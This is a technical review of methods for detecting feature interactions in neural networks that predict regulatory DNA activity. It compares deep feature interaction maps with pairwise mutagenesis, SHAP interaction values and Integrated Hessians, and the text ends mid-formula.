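# Detecting feature interactions by how attributions change when the input is perturbed

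## Background: attributions, interactions and networks that read DNA

A feature attribution method takes a trained neural network and one input, and gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the network's output. Biologists train networks to predict whether proteins will bind to a stretch of DNA, and often use attributions to find the few letters that the prediction depends on. These numbers don't show whether the effect of one part of the input depends on another, which is called a feature interaction. One family of methods looks for interactions by changing one part of the input and measuring how the attributions of the other parts change. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known of these methods, deep feature interaction maps.

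### What the networks read and what they predict

DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which must be converted to numbers before a network can process it. The usual conversion is one-hot encoding, in which each position becomes a column of four entries, with a 1 for the base present and a 0 for the other three. A sequence of length L therefore becomes a 4 × L matrix. The entries can also be fractions. *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* mentions writing an unknown base as 0.25 in all four entries. A network can process such a column even though it matches no real base, which is convenient when a method needs a "neutral" input.

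Regulatory DNA works largely through the sites where transcription factors bind. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. Humans have more than 1,600 of them, and each prefers a short DNA pattern called its motif. Biologists usually represent a motif as a position weight matrix, a table of how strongly the protein prefers each base at each position, typically 8 to 14 positions long.

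Patterns that short occur throughout the genome. Jolma, Hernandez-Corchado and colleagues (2026) point out in *GHT-SELEX demonstrates unexpectedly high intrinsic sequence specificity and complex DNA binding* that a scan of the human genome for a typical motif finds more than a million matches, very few of which the factor occupies in a cell. A common explanation is that factors need partners. Xie, Sokolov and colleagues (2025), in *DNA-guided transcription factor interactions extend human gene regulatory code*, screened more than 58,000 pairs of factors in the test tube and found 2,198 that interact on DNA, 1,329 of them with a preferred spacing or orientation. But partners can't fully explain this selectivity. Jolma and colleagues exposed 179 purified factors, one at a time, to bare fragments of the human genome, and the sites they bound overlapped surprisingly well with the sites the same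 factors occupy in living cells. So a particular motif in a particular sequence may act alone or may need a neighbour.

Neural networks are used here because sequencing assays supply so much training data. ChIP-seq records where in the genome a chosen factor sits, while DNase-seq and ATAC-seq record which stretches are accessible, meaning open enough for proteins to reach. *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* (Zeitlinger, Roy and colleagues, 2025) surveys these assays. *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) describes an early and fairly simple network trained on accessibility data. It takes 600 bases and outputs the probability that the sequence is accessible in each of 164 cell types. Its first layer slides 300 small weight matrices along the sequence. Each scores every position for a match to some pattern, much as a position weight matrix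 does, and 45% of them resemble known motifs. Later layers combine the matches and take their order and spacing into account, which is how the network can represent interactions between motifs. The last step converts a number of unlimited range, the logit, into a probability between 0 and 1.

Current networks are far larger. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes a million bases and predicts 5,930 tracks of human data, including binding and accessibility. These networks still take a one-hot matrix as input and predict numbers that an assay could have measured.

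### Three ways to score a single feature

The most direct attribution method is in silico mutagenesis (ISM), which changes a base to each of the three alternatives, runs the network each time, and records how the output changes. Greenside and colleagues score each base by the largest change. Kelley and colleagues keep two scores per position, the largest decrease and the largest increase. In one sequence that is accessible in embryonic stem cells, they found that mutations in the seven letters TGASTCA (S stands for C or G), the motif of the AP-1 complex, lowered the predicted accessibility.

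ISM is slow because it runs the network again for every mutation, and it can give a score of zero to inputs that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a toy network with two inputs whose output equals their sum until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. ISM therefore scores both at zero, although together they account for the entire output. The same can happen with a DNA sequence that has two copies of a motif when either copy would be enough on its own.

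Gradient times input takes much less computation. The gradient for an entry of the input matrix is the rate at which the output changes when that entry changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all entries. Multiplying each gradient by its entry leaves one number per position, because the entries for the three absent bases are zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains the product as a first-order Taylor approximation, a straight-line estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate's accuracy depends on how close to linear the output is over that range. In the toy network, the output is flat once the sum has passed 1, so the gradients vanish and both inputs again score zero.

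Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to get around this. It needs a second input, the reference, which stands for "nothing of interest here", and it explains the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the reference. If $x$ is the input, $r$ the reference and $C_i$ the attribution of feature $i$, then

$$\sum_i C_i = f(x) - f(r).$$

DeepLIFT's contributions have to sum to the difference in output between the input and the reference. The algorithm runs both through the network, measures the difference in each internal unit's activation, and passes the output's difference back towards the input. At each unit, its basic rule multiplies by the slope of the straight line from the unit's reference value to its current one, whereas a gradient method multiplies by the slope at the current value. In the toy network, with a reference of (0, 0), the sum goes from 0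 to 2 while the output goes from 0 to 1. The slope is therefore one half, and each input gets a contribution of 0.5, which adds up to the output difference of 1.

Two choices in DeepLIFT matter for the rest of this report, and the first is the reference. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results with a reference that has the average base frequencies at every position, and also by using shuffled copies of the sequence as references and averaging the results. Gradient times input implicitly uses an all-zero reference, which for DNA means a sequence with no bases.

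The other choice is which output to explain, and they recommend the logit over the probability. Suppose the logit is $x_1 + x_2$, with a reference of zero for both inputs. When $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, and $x_1$ gets a contribution of 0.5. When both inputs are 100, the same rise of 0.5 is split between them, so $x_1$ gets only 0.25 even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

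### Interaction, and what biologists call epistasis

Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, define an interaction as any non-additive effect. Two features interact if the function cannot be written as a sum of two parts, one that ignores the first feature and one that ignores the second. In their example, "not good", the effect of "good" on the sentiment of a review depends on the word before it.

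To test a given pair in a given sequence takes four outputs: with both features present, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. The second difference combines them:

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

It is zero when the two effects add.

| Case | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
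| The effects add | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Each strengthens the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, each feature adds 1 whether or not the other is present. When they are 0, 1, 1 and 5, each feature still adds 1 alone, so adding their separate effects gives 2 for the pair, and the remaining 3 is the interaction. The third row shows the toy network from the DeepLIFT paper, where the interaction is negative because the two inputs are redundant.

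The interaction between two features is the same whether we add them to an empty sequence or remove them from the full one. *ReFeaFi*, which applies the idea to a network that predicts where transcription starts, compares the change from removing a pair of nucleotides with the sum of the changes from removing each alone, which uses the same four outputs. The large number of pairs makes this difficult. A 600-base input has 1,800 single mutants but about 1.6 million double mutants, because it has 179,700 pairs of positions and three possible mutations at each position.

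Geneticists call this kind of interaction epistasis, and they had the concept long before there were networks to apply it to. William Bateson used the word for one mutation masking the effect of another, and Ronald Fisher used the concept more broadly. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) defines epistasis as the non-independence of mutations' effects. For two mutations, its formula is exactly the second difference, with a measured trait in place of a network's output. The paper also distinguishes epistasis relative to one particular sequence from epistasis averaged over many backgrounds. The two can differ because a third mutation may change how the first two interact.

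Whether effects are additive depends on the scale used to measure them. For two proteins binding at equilibrium, Poelwijk and colleagues note, independent effects add in the free energy of binding. Many other traits have no such natural scale, so researchers must justify their choice. *Recent insights into the genotype–phenotype relationship from massively parallel genetic assays* defines epistasis as a departure from additivity of the logarithms, so that independent effects multiply. *On the mechanistic nature of epistasis in a canonical cis-regulatory element* uses the same multiplicative baseline for gene expression driven by a real piece of regulatory DNA. Of 141 double mutants, 113 departed significantly from this baseline when a repressor protein was absent, and 83% of those had lower expression than predicted from the single mutants. With the repressor present, the sign of the epistasis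 flipped in most double mutants, even though their DNA was unchanged.

The same issue arises at a network's last step, where the logit is converted to a probability. Suppose two motifs each add 2 to the logit, with no interaction between them. If the logit starts at −4, the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.12 with one motif and to 0.50 with both, and the second difference is +0.28. If it starts at 0, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.98, and the second difference is −0.28. On the probability scale, the same pair of motifs therefore looks cooperative in a weak sequence and redundant in a strong one, even though the motifs don't interact on the logit scale. This is a second reason to work with logits, and probably the more important one for interactions.

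### Why a single attribution map is not enough

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that DeepLIFT and several other methods share a form. Each summarises the network around one input as a constant plus one number for every feature that is present:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula has no term for two features together. With two features it has three free numbers, and the network has four outputs to describe, so something has to go.

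In the last row of the table, the output is 5 with both features and 0 otherwise. The attributions must sum to 5, so a method that treats the two features alike has to give each of them 2.5. It would give the same attributions for a network with outputs of 0, 2.5, 2.5 and 5, where each feature adds 2.5 independently. The attribution maps are identical even though a feature has an effect on its own only in the second network.

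Single-feature ISM fails for a different reason, which is that it does not measure the output with both features removed. If the output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 5 with both, removing either feature from the pair lowers the output by 4. If the output with neither were −3, removing either would still lower it by 4, but the second difference would be 0 instead of 3.

An attribution map sometimes gives no credit to one of two interacting inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a reference of zero for both. DeepLIFT's basic rule and gradient times input both give all the credit to the smaller input, although setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero. Their refined rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and splits the credit equally. This map is better because it includes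 both inputs, but two independent inputs of equal strength would also get half the credit each.

Their own simulation suggests a way to detect cooperation between motifs. They inserted motifs of two factors, GATA1 and TAL1, into random 200-base sequences and trained a network on several tasks, one of which was to recognise sequences containing both. They reasoned that a good attribution method should give a motif a higher score for that task when its partner is in the sequence than when it isn't. Seeing this evidence of cooperation requires comparing the attribution maps of different sequences.

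Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, agree that additive attributions cannot capture cooperation, spacing or context, and they list techniques that go further. Most of these take one of three approaches. The first is to keep the attribution map, alter one feature, and observe how the attributions of the others change. The second is to state axioms that a fair interaction score should satisfy and derive the score from them, as is done in game theory to derive Shapley values for dividing a payoff among players. The third is to measure the network's outputs directly under many mutations, alone and in combination.

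## The case for watching attributions change: deep feature interaction maps

Two networks can have identical attribution maps even though only one of them contains an interaction. In the earlier example, each feature got an attribution of 2.5 both in the network that requires the two features together and in the one that adds their effects. We can tell these networks apart by removing the first feature and computing the attributions again. The second feature's attribution stays at 2.5 in the additive network but falls to 0 in the other, because that network's output drops to 0.

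Greenside and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. The source is the feature they alter, and the target is the feature whose attribution they watch. The feature interaction score (FIS) is the target's attribution in the original input minus its attribution after they alter the source. The FIS is 2.5 for the first network and 0 for the second.

The score can also be negative. In the toy network whose output stops rising at 1, DeepLIFT gives each of the two inputs 0.5. If we remove one input, the other accounts for the whole output, so its attribution rises to 1 and the score is −0.5. The score is positive when the intact source raises the target's attribution and negative when the source lowers it, as happens when two features are redundant.

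This approach assumes that a change in attribution reflects a change in effect. The documentation of the released code, kundajelab's *DFIM*, says that two features interact when the "effect/contribution/importance" of one depends on the other. This definition equates an effect, which is a change in the network's output, with an importance score, which is a number assigned by an attribution method. It isn't obvious that the two are interchangeable.

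### Why they didn't measure interactions directly

An alternative is to compute the second difference for each pair of features from the network's outputs, which Greenside and colleagues describe as pairwise ISM. But the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of features, and they wanted interaction maps for millions of regulatory sequences.

They had a similar objection to interaction scores from SHAP, a family of attribution methods based on Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over the possible combinations of other features, and $F$ features have $2^F$ combinations. Researchers had recently found a fast way to compute SHAP interactions, but only for models made of decision trees. For a neural network, scoring all pairs takes on the order of $F^2$ to $2^F$ computations.

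Backpropagation avoids this problem because it scores every position at once. After altering one source, we need only one more attribution map to see how the scores of all possible targets changed. The number of maps therefore grows with the number of sources, not the number of pairs.

### From one mutation to a full map

The method starts with an accurate trained network and one DNA sequence $x$ of length $L$. The output to explain is the logit for a classifier or the predicted value for a regression network. Greenside and colleagues first compute the attribution $C_t(x)$ of the base at each position $t$. They use DeepLIFT for most analyses, usually with shuffled copies of the sequence as references, and repeat some analyses with gradient times input.

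Next, they change the base at one source position $s$ to another base $\gamma$ and leave everything else alone. They compute the attributions again for this mutated sequence, $x^{s\to\gamma}$, and subtract:

$$\text{FIS}(t \mid s\to\gamma) = C_t(x) - C_t(x^{s\to\gamma}).$$

This gives the scores of all the targets for one mutation. There are three possible mutations at each position, so they repeat the procedure for the other two and keep the largest score for each target:

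$$\text{maxFIS}(t \mid s) = \max_{\gamma}\ \text{FIS}(t \mid s\to\gamma).$$

Suppose the target's attribution is 0.8 in the original sequence, and the three mutations at the source change it to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9. The scores are 0.1, 0.7 and −0.1, and the map records 0.7. Doing this for every source position fills an $L \times L$ table, the deep feature interaction map (DFIM).

Taking the maximum can make a fairly strong negative interaction almost disappear from the map. If the three mutations give scores of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, the map records only −0.1. Greenside and colleagues use the absolute value of the score when they care only about its size. That would give 0.6 here but lose the sign. Someone looking for redundant or competing features would do better to keep all three signed scores.

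### Motifs and genetic variants

Single bases are often too fine a unit. A geneticist may want to know whether a variant, a one-letter difference between people's genomes, affects a nearby motif as a whole. For a target motif that occupies a set of positions $T$, Greenside and colleagues add up the attributions of its bases before and after the mutation:

$$\text{FIS}(T \mid s\to\gamma) = \sum_{t\in T} C_t(x) - \sum_{t\in T} C_t(x^{s\to\gamma}).$$

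They used this approach to look for sequence features whose attributions change in response to variants known to alter protein binding. The score sums the changes across the whole motif, so if one base gains as much attribution as another loses, the score is zero.

When the source is also a motif, there are many more ways to alter it. They considered trying every single-base mutation within the motif and keeping the largest score, but judged this infeasible for long motifs. A ten-base motif would take 30 mutated sequences, which is manageable for one motif but adds up over a genome. A single mutation may also leave the motif partly working.

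They instead erase the whole source motif at once by replacing each of its bases with a column of background frequencies. Let $f_{GC}$ be the fraction of bases in the background that are G or C. At every position in the source motif, the new column is

$$\text{C and G: } \frac{f_{GC}}{2}, \qquad \text{A and T: } \frac{1-f_{GC}}{2}.$$

The four entries sum to 1, as they do for a real base. In their simulated sequences 46% of the bases were G or C, so C and G get 0.23 each and A and T get 0.27 each. If $x^{S\to bg}$ is the sequence with the source motif $S$ erased in this way, the score is

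$$\text{FIS}(T \mid S) = \sum_{t\in T} C_t(x) - \sum_{t\in T} C_t(x^{S\to bg}).$$

For the simulation, Greenside and colleagues also used background frequencies as DeepLIFT's reference, so the erased motif matches the reference exactly. DeepLIFT attributes nothing to a position that matches its reference, so the motif is absent in DeepLIFT's terms. With shuffled sequences as references, the erased positions do differ from the reference.

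### Why the score has a direction

Pairwise ISM gives the same result whichever feature we name first, because it uses the same four outputs. The feature interaction score can depend on the order. If we alter feature A and watch B, we compare B's attribution in the original sequence with its attribution in one that lacks A. If we swap their roles, we compare A's attribution in the original sequence with its attribution in one that lacks B. The map can therefore have different values at row A, column B and row B, column A.

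A network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, and both references are zero. DeepLIFT's basic rule, as Shrikumar and colleagues describe it, gives all the credit to the smaller input, so the attributions are 0 and 1.

- If the larger input is the source, setting it to zero reduces the output to zero. The smaller input's attribution falls from 1 to 0, and the score is 1.
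- If the smaller input is the source, the larger input's attribution is 0 both before and after. The score is 0.

The network treats its two inputs the same way, so the asymmetry must come from how DeepLIFT divides the credit. Under DeepLIFT's refined rule, each input's attribution starts at 0.5 and drops to 0 when the other input is removed, so the score is 0.5 in both directions.

The direction of the score is therefore not evidence of a biological order, such as one protein having to bind before the other. It is safer to compute the score in both directions and examine the attributions themselves if the two results differ greatly. Greenside and colleagues checked both directions for the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs and found similar distributions of scores.

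### Averaging maps over many sequences

A single map describes one sequence, so an interaction in it may be a quirk of that sequence. To find interactions that recur, Greenside and colleagues average over a collection of sequences. For a given pair of positions, they select the sequences that have the same base at the source position and the same base at the target position, then average the scores, or their absolute values, for each mutation.

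The average makes sense only if a position plays the same role in every sequence. That was true of their data on Cbf1, a yeast transcription factor. Every DNA sequence there had the same six-letter core, CACGTG, with five variable bases on either side, and the network took the ten variable bases as its input. The results fill four 40 × 40 tables, one for each original base at the source. The rows are the 40 combinations of source position and replacement base, and the columns are the 40 possible targets, four bases at each of ten positions.

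They then combined the four tables into one by taking the largest average over the possible replacement bases. Averaging before taking the maximum affects the result. Suppose three mutations at a source score 2, 0 and 0 in one sequence and 0, 2 and 0 in another. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 0, so the combined map records 1. Taking the maximum in each sequence and then averaging would give 2. Averaging first favours interactions where the same mutation has a similar effect across the collection, which is probably better for finding a general rule.

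The Cbf1 maps show averages of absolute scores, so positive and negative interactions don't cancel out. A high value therefore indicates that two bases interact strongly across many sequences, but not whether they reinforce or weaken each other.

Motifs in genomic sequences rarely sit at fixed positions, so this kind of table doesn't work for them. In the study of GATA1 and TAL1, Greenside and colleagues pooled the scores of all motif pairs and grouped them by distance instead.

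### Which scores are large enough to count

Almost any change to a sequence shifts some attributions slightly, so a map contains few exact zeros. To decide which scores stand out, Greenside and colleagues compare them with scores from sequences that should contain no meaningful motif pairs. They make these by shuffling each input in a way that breaks up most of its motifs but preserves its dinucleotide counts (how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs).

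They compute the score for every pair of bases in the shuffled sequences and fit a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the results. The p-value of a real score is the probability of drawing a score at least that extreme from the curve. Fitting a curve, rather than counting shuffled scores, lets them assign a p-value even to a score larger than any in the shuffled sequences, but it relies on the curve having the right shape far from its centre.

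They count p-values below 0.05 as significant, after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is needed because a 1,000-base sequence has 3,000 possible single mutations, each with 999 targets, which makes about 3 million scores. Even if the network contained no interactions, we would expect about 150,000 scores to pass an uncorrected threshold of 0.05.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure deals with this by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest rank $k$ for which

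$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m},$$

and accepts the $k$ scores with the smallest p-values. The aim is to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted scores below 5%. If only one of the 3 million scores reflected a real interaction, its p-value would need to be below about 0.00000002, which puts it more than five standard deviations from the centre of the curve. Motif-level maps involve far fewer tests, so the threshold is much less severe.

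### How much computation the method saves

A full interaction map for a 1,000-base sequence requires 3,001 attribution maps, one for the original and one for each of the 3,000 single mutants. Averaging attributions over several references multiplies the number of passes, so ten references require 30,010.

Pairwise ISM needs about 4.5 million passes for the double mutants, because there are 499,500 pairs of positions and nine ways to mutate each pair. It also needs 3,000 passes for the single mutants and one for the original. That is about 1,500 times as many passes as DFIM needs with one reference, and 150 times as many with ten.

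But these passes are not equally expensive. ISM only runs the network forwards, while an attribution method also has to go backwards. Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *fastISM*, timed several methods on 1,000-base sequences, using a network similar to Basset with a single output. Ordinary ISM took 27.36 seconds per 100 sequences. Gradient times input took 0.04 seconds, and DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT, took 1.75 seconds with ten references. At those speeds, scoring all the pairs in one sequence would take roughly as long as this:

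| Method | Runs or passes | Time for one sequence | Time for a million sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFIM with gradient times input | 3,001 | 1 second | 2 weeks |
| DFIM with DeepSHAP, ten references | 30,010 | 53 seconds | 20 months |
| Pairwise ISM | 4.5 million | 7 minutes | 13 years |

So DFIM is still faster, but with DeepSHAP the advantage is about eightfold rather than 150-fold. The choice of attribution method affects running time more than the choice between DeepSHAP-based maps and pairwise ISM. With either of these two methods, analyzing a million sequences at single-base resolution is a large job unless the work is spread over many machines.

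The advantage shrinks further when the network has many outputs. One forward pass gives a mutation's effect on every output, whereas backpropagation needs a separate pass for each. For a network that predicts accessibility in 164 cell types, as Basset does, making a map of a 1,000-base sequence for every cell type would take 4.9 million passes with ten references, more than the 4.5 million runs of pairwise ISM.

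DFIM's computational advantage can also vanish when there are only a few features. For ten motifs, DFIM needs 11 attribution maps, or 110 passes with ten references. Pairwise ISM needs only 56 runs, for 45 double mutants, ten single mutants and the original. Greenside and colleagues describe DFIM as most efficient for a small set of features chosen in advance. DFIM does run fastest with so few features, but measuring the interactions directly also takes the least computation then. The computational case for DFIM is strongest for a single-base map of a long sequence for one output.

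Researchers who compare DFIM with newer methods now call it slow. Ullah and Ben-Hur (2021), in *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features*, introduced SATORI, which looks for interactions in a network's attention layer. This layer calculates how much weight each position should give to every other position, and SATORI uses these weights to find candidate interactions without altering the sequence. It ran 8 to 20 times faster than their implementation of the feature interaction score. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, found that SATORI was more than 100 times faster on a deeper network. DFIM was too slow to run on the deeper networks in their experiments on human promoters and on accessible DNA in the plant Arabidopsis.

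These comparisons put DFIM at some disadvantage. Ullah and Ben-Hur implemented it with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients at many points between a reference and the input, and Jabeen and Ben-Hur reused that implementation. In the timings by Nair and colleagues, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps took almost 60 times as long as gradient times input, so a faster attribution method might close much of the gap. SATORI also requires a network with a suitable attention layer, whereas DFIM works with any network that an attribution method can handle.

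### The released code and the stated caveats

kundajelab released the method as a Python package. For each mutation, the user specifies a sequence, the start and end of the source, and one or more target regions. The example in the documentation alters a motif in the middle of a 100-base sequence and measures the response across all 100 bases. The package creates the mutated sequences, computes the attributions, subtracts them and assembles the map. It has separate functions for pairs of bases, pairs of motifs, and a motif with individual bases.

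Users can choose any attribution method in the accompanying DeepLIFT package, including gradient times input. The optional significance test requires repeating the whole calculation on shuffled sequences, which at least doubles the computation. The figures above don't include this extra computation. The code seems to have had little maintenance. The ecosyste.ms index entry *Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM)*, last refreshed in October 2024, dates the latest update to April 2019.

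Greenside and colleagues restrict the method to sequences that an accurate network predicts correctly, since an attribution for a wrong prediction explains a mistake. Ullah and Ben-Hur applied a similar filter when they classified sequences into two groups, keeping only positive test sequences to which the network gave a probability above 0.70. This filter covers the original sequences but not the mutants, most of which nobody has tested in a laboratory. Researchers therefore usually cannot check one of the two predictions behind each feature interaction score.

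Different network architectures may learn different interactions from the same data. A map describes one trained network, so an interaction that appears in only one of several equally accurate networks is weak evidence about biology.

They also warn that any weakness of the attribution method carries over to the interaction scores, and they recommend using more than one method. Their own results were broadly the same with DeepLIFT and with gradients, including in a simulation where they had planted the interactions. This agreement suggests that the choice between those two methods matters little, but it is less informative about the perturbation, because both analyses altered the source in the same way.

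## The case for scores derived from axioms: Shapley interactions and Integrated Hessians

Greenside and colleagues chose their score because a change in attribution is an intuitive sign of interaction and takes fairly little compute to calculate. Other researchers think this is the wrong place to start. They first list the properties a good score must have, called axioms, and then look for a score that has them, ideally the only one that does.

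An example from ordinary attribution shows the appeal of axioms. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes two small decision trees that turn two symptoms into a risk score. The first tree gives a score of 80 to a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. The second gives the same scores, except that a cough adds 10. An older attribution method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each symptom with the change in the average prediction at the branch that tests for it. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives the cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second, where the cough matters more, because the second tree tests for the cough first. The consistency axiom rules out such results by requiring that a feature's attribution not fall when its effect on the output grows.

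### Shapley values and SHAP interaction values

The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging over every order. Suppose we reveal the features to the model one at a time and record how much the output changes when we reveal feature $i$. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

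Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $f(S)$ is the model's average output when we know only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the first tree's average output is 20 when we know neither symptom, 40 when we know only that the patient has one of them, and 80 when we know the patient has both. The fever therefore adds 20 if we learn of it first and 40 if we learn of it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The cough's is also 30. In the second tree, the cough gets 35 and the fever 30. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the first tree's 60 points between the symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split.

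We can treat pairs in the same way. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages the second difference over contexts. A context is a set $S$ of other features that are present while we add or remove the pair:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = \big[f(S\cup\{i,j\}) - f(S\cup\{j\})\big] - \big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of $i$ when $j$ is present, and the second is its effect when $j$ is absent. As Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, an index of 0.1 means that masking $j$ reduces the contribution of $i$ by 0.1. The average gives equal weight to each context size, from no other features to all of them.

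Lundberg and colleagues split this index equally between cells $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ of a table and call each half a SHAP interaction value. Each diagonal cell holds a feature's main effect, which is its Shapley value minus its interaction values. In the first tree, the second difference is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, so each off-diagonal cell gets 10 and each symptom has a main effect of 20. The four cells add up to 60, the difference between the patient's risk and the average. The second tree has the same interaction because the extra 10 points for a cough don't depend on the fever.

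We can also get the same number by computing the Shapley value of $i$ with $j$ fixed as present, computing it again with $j$ absent, and taking half the difference. This is very close to a feature interaction score, since it removes a source and measures how a target's attribution changes. In the fever example, a feature interaction score based on Shapley values would also be 10. But DFIM leaves the other features in place when it alters the source, whereas the SHAP interaction value averages over contexts in which any of them may be missing. The SHAP interaction value is also always symmetric, so it has no direction.

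The number of contexts still doubles with each added feature, which was Greenside and colleagues' objection to SHAP. Lundberg and colleagues' shortcut for decision trees explained a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Running it twice for each feature gives the interactions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes SHAP interaction values as the first way to score interactions in single predictions, apart from listing the paths through a tree. For neural networks, researchers usually estimate the index from a random sample of contexts.

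Averaging can also hide differences between contexts. Deng and colleagues split the index by context size in networks for images, text and 3D point clouds. Interactions were strong when very few or nearly all of the other features were present, and weak in between. A biologist studying one regulatory sequence probably cares most about the nearly complete contexts, but the average also includes many contexts unlike any real sequence.

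### Integrated Hessians: an attribution of an attribution

Integrated Gradients is an attribution method that also comes from axioms but uses gradients instead of contexts. It moves the input in a straight line from the reference $r$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

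Like DeepLIFT's contributions, these attributions sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, a property known as completeness.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, noticed that $\phi_i(x)$ is itself a function of the input, so we can apply Integrated Gradients to it. The result tells us how much feature $j$ contributed to the attribution of feature $i$:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j\big(\phi_i(x)\big).$$

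The derivation takes two steps. First, we differentiate $\phi_i$ with respect to $x_j$. The gradient inside the integral becomes a second derivative, and the chain rule adds a factor of $\alpha$. Then we average this along the line from $r$ to $x$, using $\beta$ for the position on the line. At position $\beta$ the distance $x_i - r_i$ has shrunk to $\beta(x_i - r_i)$, which adds a factor of $\beta$. For two different features, this gives

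$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i-r_i)(x_j-r_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(r+\alpha\beta(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives, hence the name Integrated Hessians.

The table is symmetric, so $\Gamma_{ij} = \Gamma_{ji}$, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. It is also complete, meaning that each row sums to that feature's attribution and the whole table sums to $f(x) - f(r)$. Janizek and colleagues argue that without completeness it is unclear what the size of an interaction score means.

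Integrated Hessians therefore also measures changes in attribution. At the reference, every attribution is zero. As the input moves towards $x$, the attribution of $i$ grows to its final value, and row $i$ of the table divides that growth among the features. DFIM changes one source and holds the rest fixed, whereas Integrated Hessians changes all the features together and then calculates how much of the growth is due to each.

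Janizek and colleagues illustrate the method with XOR, a function whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. With both features off as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each feature an attribution of zero whether both are off or both are on. Integrated Hessians distinguishes these inputs. When both features are on, it gives each a positive main effect and the pair a negative interaction, so the total is zero. The second derivative at the input itself misses the interaction, because their trained network is flat around all four inputs. DFIM also detects the interaction when both features are on, since turning one off raises the other's attribution from 0 to 1, which gives a score of −1.

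Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) turned this idea into a general theory in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. They treat attribution as an operator $A_i$ that turns the function $f$ into another function, the attribution of feature $i$. Applying two operators in a row, $A_iA_jf$, gives Integrated Hessians, and applying three gives interactions among triples. They prove that if $f$ is a sum of separate effects, $A_iA_jf$ is zero for every pair of different features, which is a basic requirement for an interaction score.

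The theory was tested on a smooth statistical model fitted to 500 noisy samples from a formula with eight features. In the formula, $x_4$ and $x_5$ each have an individual effect, $x_5$ and $x_6$ also interact as a pair, and the first three features and the last three each interact as a triple. The second- and third-order attributions recovered the pairs and triples. In a model of house prices in Taipei, distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly, while other features acted alone. Nobody knows the true interactions in the housing data, so only the simulation tests whether the method is accurate.

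### Why ReLU networks need smoothing

Integrated Hessians requires second derivatives, but many neural networks have no useful ones because their units use ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)$. ReLU makes the whole network piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero within each linear region and undefined at the boundaries where the slope changes.

The toy network from the DeepLIFT paper, whose output stops rising at 1, has this problem. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line $x_1+x_2=1$, so the entire interaction lies on that line.

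Janizek and colleagues get around this by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right),$$

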